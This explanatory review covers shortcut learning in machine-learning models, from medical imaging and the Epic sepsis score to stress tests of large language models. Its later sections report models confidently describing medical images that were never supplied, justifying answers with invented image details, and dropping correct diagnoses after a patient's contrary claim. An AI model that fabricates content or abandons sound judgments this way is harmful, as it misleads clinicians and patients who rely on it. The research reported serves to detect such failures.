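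Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same collection more closely. They took ten networks trained on it with different seeds and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph. They suggest that earlier studies missed such reversals because those studies sampled too narrow a range of models. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

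A structural conflict should produce a falling line when models' performance after a shift is plotted against their performance before it. The more a model relies on a cue that later becomes misleading, the better it does before the shift and the worse it does afterwards. Teney and colleagues added this pattern to four that an earlier large study had described.

| Pattern across models | Usual explanation | Value of the held-out score for choosing a model |
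|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after the shift rises together | Mild shift | Good |
| Similar accuracy before, very different accuracy after | Underspecification | Little |
| No clear pattern | Underspecification, often in a task that is hard to learn | Little |
| Every model does badly after the shift | Severe shift | None |
| Accuracy after falls as accuracy before rises | Conflict between the training goal and the intended use | Misleading |

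Developers need labelled data from after the shift to draw such a graph, so the table is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data can also reverse the relation when the inputs contain many irrelevant features. They also derived conditions under which a linear classifier will have a large error after the shift.

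How often the relation holds also depends on which shifts researchers study. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular benchmarks show a rising line because they contain no harmful change in a shortcut cue. If so, the rising lines are poor evidence that shortcuts are rare.

A positive overall correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide a negative correlation on much of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then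 used an optimisation procedure to search for test images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. They found a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on this subset.

A search like this might have found the reversal by chance. To check, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using some models and measured the correlation in others, and the reversal remained even when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most difficult images had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The examples that showed the reversal made up about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

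The reversal did not appear in models that link images with text and were not trained for these tasks. Their correlations on the selected images were at least 0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, since both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or equally familiar if their training data included the public datasets.

The study is strong evidence that an average can hide a large group of failures. It helps less with predicting them, because the search needs labelled test images and the answers of many trained models. A designer also could not easily have guessed which X-rays would be in the subset. For example, one clinical label, for certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all of them.

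### Cues that people cannot see

Designers who search their data for possible shortcuts can list only the cues they can notice, and some cues are invisible to people. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Black, White or Asian) from X-rays alone, which clinical experts cannot easily do. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same collection as the training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other collections. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) published the study in a journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*.

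The researchers tested several explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with an AUC of at most 0.61, so neither explained much. Removing information about bone density left the AUC at 0.94 or higher. They also filtered the images by frequency, where low frequencies carry the broad light and dark areas and high frequencies carry fine, pixel-to-pixel detail that often looks like noise to a person. Race remained predictable across the frequency spectrum and from every region of the body in the image, so a designer could not remove the information by deleting a single frequency band or region.

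A network can also pick up this information without being trained to predict race. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. This proves that the features contained information about race, but not that the network used it to diagnose disease. If it did, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell.

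*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives a reason for caution about what the X-ray networks had found. In ultrasound videos of the heart, models predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those results carried over poorly between institutions. The paper concludes that the models probably inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. The X-ray networks may have worked differently, since heart ultrasound may simply contain less information about race than X-rays do. But if they did rely on a mixture of weak cues, that would also be hard for a designer to anticipate.

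Describing a cue in words can be difficult even after its effects are known. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the images in their reversed subsets. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur" for wildlife photographs, but the method did not give consistent results. They add that some features models rely on may have no description in ordinary language.

### Human-like scores and human-like methods

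People also tend to overlook shortcuts that they could have seen, because they assume that a system with human-like results must work in a human-like way. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption". In their example, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart very similar colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats had been smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Someone who assumes the task is visual will vary the colours and the lighting, but may never think of varying the smell.

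Language models make the assumption more tempting because they answer in fluent sentences and people use them for tasks nobody has tested them on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict where such a model will succeed. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles.

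For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. The researchers used that model to work out which questions people would trust various language models to answer. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when mistakes had serious consequences, because a few good answers made people overconfident about the largest models.

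A more capable model can therefore make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model will give it only arithmetic, and it will get every question right. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the user may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided evenly among them, it will get a third wrong.

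Learned shortcuts are likely to produce this uneven ability. People expect a model's skills to be grouped like a person's, so they assume that a model that can solve the hard version of a problem can also solve the easy one. But a model that relies on a shortcut succeeds where its cue works, so it may solve some problems and fail others within what people think of as one subject. Vafa and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts, however, and their study covered models of the GPT-4 generation, which newer systems have overtaken. Their participants also saw only one answer before revising an estimate, whereas regular users have much more experience to draw on.

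### What designers can foresee

Designers can often recognise risky data before training. Data from several sources is risky if the sources differ in how common each label is, as the two hospitals did. Records are also risky if they reflect what staff did as well as the patient's condition, as the time of a blood test does. A model is more likely to use a cue that is strong, simple and easy to extract (see the previous section).

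Designers can sometimes estimate how much damage a change would do, too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied what happens when the source of the data is correlated with the label and this correlation later changes. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. Across five training runs with different seeds, worst-group accuracy before the change did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it, but the size of the change did, almost linearly. Five runs are not many, but the result suggests that designers can learn more about this risk by asking how far the correlation might move than by comparing models' held-out scores.

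Given a short list of candidate cues, designers may be able to predict which one a model will prefer. The LessWrong forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives each feature a single number for its strength. When two features both predicted the label in training, classifiers usually followed the one with the higher number. But the numbers are specific to each classification method, and someone has to think of both features first.

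Other researchers try to forecast a finished model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled examples, but these forecasts are least reliable when a shortcut causes the failure. Many of the methods use the model's confidence or measure how much the inputs have changed. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) points out that a model can be confident while it is wrong, and that the size of a shift does not show whether it is harmful. A large change in the background may not affect one model, while a small change in a cue can make another fail. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such forecasting methods and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups had strong shortcut correlations. They did much better on subgroups without them, where the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

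*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* proposes predicting how well a model will generalize to a new setting by checking whether it uses the same circuits there as in the old one. Circuits are the parts of the network that produce its answer. This method gave the best predictions on the paper's three image benchmarks. But it requires a trained model and examples from the new setting, so it cannot tell designers before training which cue their model will learn.

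Which shortcut a model will learn remains the hardest part to foresee, because it can differ between two runs of the same program. A stress test checks for a requirement that the held-out test misses. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that its result applies to one trained model, not to the model's architecture or training method. In their language experiments, a model's result on one stress test was also a poor predictor of its results on most of the others. Designers who retrain a model on the same data with the same code therefore need to repeat all the tests on the new copy.

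## What shortcuts have been found in medical and other practical systems?

Most failures that researchers have traced to a particular cue seem to come from medicine. The early cases involve image recognition. In two of the best known, researchers trained the models for the study, and no hospital used them on patients.

### Early cases in medical imaging

The invented example of the two hospitals resembles a real study. Zech and colleagues trained research models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for an outside test. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

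A pneumonia model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But when the researchers tested it on each hospital's images separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined figure was higher probably because the model could also raise its AUC by giving Mount Sinai's patients higher scores than NIH's. Most of the apparent fall in Indiana therefore comes from the inflated combined figure. The model did slightly better in Indiana than models trained at either hospital alone, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 there. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these differences may be due to chance.

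To test whether the unequal rates of pneumonia caused the problem, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have removed the cue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

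A model trained and used at a single hospital can also learn this kind of shortcut. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers did not notice the visible differences between the scanners' images until they looked through the images afterwards.

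The COVID-19 pandemic produced datasets with even stronger shortcut cues. Several groups of developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained research models on data assembled this way. Their 408 positive images came from a collection built from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from NIH. The models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data, in which both kinds of image came from the same region, also did much worse on outside images.

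The researchers looked for the cues with heat maps, which often highlighted the side markers and the edges of the image. They also trained a second type of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and edges. Finally, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect.

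This is strong evidence that the model used the markers. The evidence on how much the models relied on real signs of disease is less direct. Some other possible shortcut cues, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, were as easy to detect in the Spanish images as in the original ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on these cues.

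The third early case involved a melanoma-detecting network already approved as a medical device in Europe, which Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. The researchers compared the network's answers on three sets of images, each showing 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). Ink raised the network's melanoma scores, which caused more false alarms and significantly lowered its specificity. Heat maps linked these false alarms to the ink. A likely explanation is that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them. The study used selected images, so it does not show how many patients received a wrong result in practice.

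### Cancer pathology

Newer research has found shortcuts that are part of the disease itself. Doctors choose some cancer treatments by testing the tumour for biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. These tests take time and cost money, so researchers have trained models to predict the results from microscope images of stained tissue, which pathologists already use for diagnosis.

Dawood, Minhas and colleagues examined such models in a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering. They used samples from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The study evaluated leading machine learning methods, not a product in hospital use. It compared each model with an ideal one that would respond only to the biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

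Biomarkers often occur together, which makes this ideal hard to reach. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting MSI.

Invented figures show how well this can work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI, and the BRAF mutation is present in 100 of these 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI, but does so perfectly, would label the 200 tumours with MSI "mutated" and the rest "not mutated". It would be right about 860 of the 1,000 tumours, with an AUC of 0.80. But half of its labels for tumours with MSI would be wrong and, as with the hospital mark, its AUC within either group would be only 0.50.

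Doctors need to distinguish the two biomarkers because they point to different treatments. A model that confuses them could lead to the wrong treatment even if its overall AUC is high, the researchers warn in a passage quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*.

The researchers identified the shortcuts by testing the models within groups of patients who shared another trait, such as high-grade breast cancer or tumours with MSI. Accuracy fell substantially within these groups, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Models that predicted MSI itself also did worse when the researchers grouped patients by related biomarkers.

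Part of the models' success probably came from recognising a tumour's grade, which describes how abnormal its cells look and which pathologists already assess. On some tasks the models' accuracy was just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions from grade alone, and some of that gain may have come from related biomarkers. The researchers still see uses for such models in research and in deciding which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

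### A sepsis score in hospital use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model takes its inputs from the patient's record and uses a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method than the neural networks in the imaging studies.

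That record also reflects what the staff already think. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture or a lactate test, or start antibiotics or fluids. If a model raises its score after such orders, it may be accurate without telling the doctor anything new.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this problem in records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model was in daily use. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays, and in 85% of those, staff had ordered at least one of the four tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers measured the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

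| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when a warning would be most useful. The blood culture appears to have been the most informative order. Excluding only the predictions made after a blood culture order reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding only those made after an order for fluids reduced it to 0.61.

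The loss of this cue probably does not explain the whole fall. The model had less information of every kind early in a stay. The scoring method may also have exaggerated the difference, because the researchers gave each stay the highest score the model produced in the period they were examining. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, against 86 for the others, so they had more chances of a high score when all predictions counted. But they met the criteria after a median of five hours, which left little time for a high score before then.

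The study also did not measure how much each input contributed to the score. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the researchers suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. A spokesperson for Epic replied that organisations with different ways of working had reported benefits for patients. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* goes further and states that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than physiology. Kamran and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't prove it.

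Results from other hospitals also suggest that the alerts often came too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window around sepsis, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only those made before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. At Michigan the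 figures were 0.82 and 0.80, a much smaller gap than Kamran and colleagues found there for the first version, although the two studies used different definitions of sepsis.

The new version therefore seems to depend much less on the orders clinicians place when they already suspect sepsis. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, but it remains accurate before the most obvious of these appear in the record.

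Clinicians' suspicion also affects the labels, and this is harder to correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so the study left out cases of sepsis that nobody suspected. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the model could anticipate the cases that doctors go on to treat.

False alarms also remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUC of 0.86 from each patient's highest score but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Because staff have to respond to individual alerts, this gap is a reason to be careful with the higher figure, though it is not evidence of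 a shortcut.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report.

### Outside medicine

In their review, Geirhos and colleagues describe an experimental tool that Amazon built to pick out strong job candidates from their CVs. Amazon trained it on past hiring decisions, and it favoured men. Removing the applicants' gender did not solve the problem, because the model could infer it from other cues, such as the name of a women's college. A held-out test would not have exposed this fault, because the past decisions used as correct answers had the same bias. Amazon eventually abandoned the project.

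Few public reports about driving or content moderation seem to meet the same standard. A self-driving car may crash because its sensors failed rather than because it followed a shortcut, and a moderation system may delete a harmless post because the post was ambiguous even to people. To trace such a failure to a learned cue, investigators usually need to change the cue while leaving everything else alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. That requires access to the model, which companies seldom give to outsiders. Tanaka and colleagues' 2026 work on choosing search algorithms meets this standard, but it tested research models, not products in use.

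### How common are such failures?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many other systems researchers have checked without finding a shortcut. Such results are less likely to be published. Only the Epic score was in daily use when researchers examined it. The melanoma detector was an approved product, but they tested it outside ordinary practice. The others were research models or an experimental tool.

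The published cases may also come from data that made shortcuts unusually likely. DeGrave and colleagues describe their first dataset as close to the worst possible case. Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia was extremely high, partly because most of its images showed patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labels counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Even so, Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in performance between familiar and outside hospitals in two of their five comparisons.

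*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast. It found them in the one collection that computer scientists had put together, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. This suggests that shortcuts may depend on how people assemble the data, but four collections are too few to estimate how much, and the study tested only those two cues.

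A model's accuracy can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a learned shortcut. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists many possible causes in pathology, including differences in staining, scanners and the mix of patients. Hospitals may also use different laboratory tests to establish the right answer. In one study the review discusses, a model's disagreement with a laboratory test could have reflected a real difference between two ways of testing for the same defect.

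The public record probably also misses many shortcuts. A model that relies on a cue found at every hospital will pass a test at an outside hospital. Developers have little incentive to publish their own failures. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without checking them locally. Epic's first sepsis model had been available for about six years before Kamran and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of sepsis predictions made before treatment.

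Some shortcuts may have done little harm because the models never reached patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic. It names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### When is a correlated cue legitimate?

A cue can help predict a medical outcome without causing it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) discusses a research model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, because families and staff tend to call a priest when they expect a patient to die.

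The objection to using priests' visits as a cue is that they depend on customs that can change. If priests began visiting every patient, or stopped visiting, the model's predictions could become wrong even though the patients' health had not changed. Doctors might then act too late or treat patients unnecessarily. Abgrall and colleagues also give the opposing argument, that factors without a clear causal link can make predictions much more accurate and that medicine does not fully understand the causes of every disease. They mention a commercial system that predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pulse wave, although its output has no simple physiological explanation.

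A model that relies on a stable cue can still fail. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because this treatment is common, a model that detects the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere. But it would be of little use in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive without a tube and the model might miss the condition.

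Whether a cue is legitimate therefore depends on the decision the prediction is meant to support. MSI is a reasonable cue for deciding which bowel tumours to test first for a BRAF mutation, but it cannot replace the test when a doctor is choosing a drug. Similarly, a hospital could use blood culture orders to estimate how many beds it will need for sepsis patients, but a doctor who has just ordered a culture learns nothing from an alert triggered by that order.

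## Do large language models and agents still take shortcuts?

In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that language models could pass inference tests, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, by relying on telltale words and sentence structures instead of meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) cites this work as a precursor to its study of much larger models.

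Developers now train models on so much text that nobody can list the cues in it. Testers therefore mostly look for shortcuts by removing or changing part of a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### Medical questions without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined six leading models and six medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most of their stress tests used multiple-choice questions that combine a short case history with one or more images, taken from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The researchers first removed the images.

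| Model | JAMA, with and without images | NEJM, with and without images | 175 NEJM questions that need the image, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87%, 83% | 81%, 68% | 66%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85%, 75% | 80%, 65% | 67%, 37% |
| o3 | 85%, 83% | 81%, 67% | 62%, 38% |
| o4-mini | 80%, 78% | 76%, 66% | 59%, 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 69% | 67%, 37% | 46%, 3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38%, 33% | 33%, 25% | not reported |

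A small loss does not prove a shortcut, because the case history may contain the answer. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. The last column is better evidence because it covers questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give about 35 right answers out of 175. GPT-5 got 66, which is far too many to be luck. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it often declined to answer.

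The researchers then looked for the cues behind these answers. When they shuffled the options without showing the images, GPT-5 got ten fewer answers right out of 175, Gemini 2.5 Pro seven fewer and o3 eleven fewer, while o4-mini's score did not change. This is weak evidence that the models relied on the order of the options, because shuffling also changed some scores by similar amounts when the images were present. With the images, GPT-5 got eight more answers right after shuffling and o4-mini got six fewer.

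Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. The researchers replaced one to four of them with options from unrelated questions. As they replaced more, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 38% to 20%, the level of guessing. With the image, it rose from 66% to 91%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so the models' above-chance accuracy without the image must have depended on the original wrong options. The models may have memorised published questions along with their options, or learned how exam writers choose wrong answers.

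Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" gave models without the image a reasonable way to decline. Yet accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which suggests that they mostly ruled out "Unknown". Only o3's accuracy fell, by about 3 points.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The researchers see the drop as evidence that the models had learned fixed links between images and answers. But both models still chose the new answer far more often than chance would predict, so they must often have used the new image. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

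The final test asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. In the explanations, the researchers found right answers supported by details that were not in the image. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the intended cue.

### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, turned the removal of images into a single measure:

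mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

A model that gets 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. When the images were removed, the prompt still referred to an image and did not mention that it was missing. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. The benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

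For three of the models, the researchers also report how many questions each answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. These counts give the following mirage scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 71% | 71% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 67% | 75% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63% | 73% | 55% |

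Asadi and colleagues state that the models' accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding images. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 80% with the images and guesses at random without them has a score of about 63%. With five options and 65% accuracy with the images, random guessing gives a score of about 31%. A high score therefore means less on yes-or-no questions, such as the VQA-RAD questions in this study.

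### Is the fault in the model or the benchmark?

The benchmarks are partly at fault. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. The wording of the questions and answer options in both the training and held-out sets must therefore contain enough cues for a high score.

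The researchers also wrote 200 questions about non-existent images, such as one asking which type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. A flawed benchmark cannot explain this fault in the models, which would matter in practice whenever an upload failed.

How a model responds to a missing image also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Benchmark designers often use such prompts to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they may miss some.

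A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o lost accuracy largely because it declined to answer, which developers can train a model to do, so the drop does not prove that it used the original images better than the other models did.

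None of these results prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to isolate visual ability by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, accuracy with images was 15% to 23%, while guessing gives 20%. The selection may have lowered these scores, because removing questions whose text suggests the right answer leaves a larger share whose text suggests a wrong one. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the level of guessing.

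Better questions may not fully solve the problem. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from cues in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, which cleaning up the text would not prevent. They compared pairs of answers about the same image, one of which resembled the model's answer without the image. Simple classifiers could usually identify that answer from the difference in internal activity. The classifiers were most accurate on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little context. The study covered only two open models and has not established that this activity causes the mirages.

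### When sentence patterns stand in for meaning

Shortcuts also occur in text-only tasks. Shaib and colleagues studied patterns in the order of parts of speech. A model they trained answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which share the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

To produce the effect under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that only the pattern indicated the kind of fact. They then presented the facts in patterns used for other kinds of fact.

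| Size of model (billions of weights) | Usual pattern | Another kind's pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Usual pattern, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy, while reversing the meaning of key words hardly affected it. The larger models were no less dependent on the pattern. But random words lowered accuracy sharply, so the models were not relying on the pattern alone.

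The evidence from models already in use is weaker. After the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 69% with familiar phrasings and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o's training included the relevant data. Their method also favours such a gap, because they counted a phrasing as familiar if the model had just answered correctly with it. A slightly altered version was therefore likely to succeed too, whatever the reason. They tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

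### Clinical cases in patients' own words

Benchmark questions usually present a case in tidy medical language, but real patients ramble, get upset and contradict their test results. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 clinical cases, each in a clean version and a more realistic one.

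On the clean versions, the models found 92.5% to 95% of the relevant information, and five of the seven correctly identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. With irrelevant detail added, the models' scores on an index of information extraction ranged from 0.64 to 4.98. That range exaggerates the effect of the added detail, because the index also rewards concise answers and the models' scores already differed on the clean versions. GPT-5 scored about 5.1 on clean text, compared with 2.67 for a compressed version of the open model Qwen3. With the added detail, GPT-5's score fell by only 2%, while the compressed model's fell by 60%.

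The results on contradictions are easier to interpret. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the clean version of the case but dropped that diagnosis after the denial. In such cases, it reversed 27% of its correct judgments, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. A small Qwen3 model also reversed 27%, and a version with extra medical training reversed 50%.

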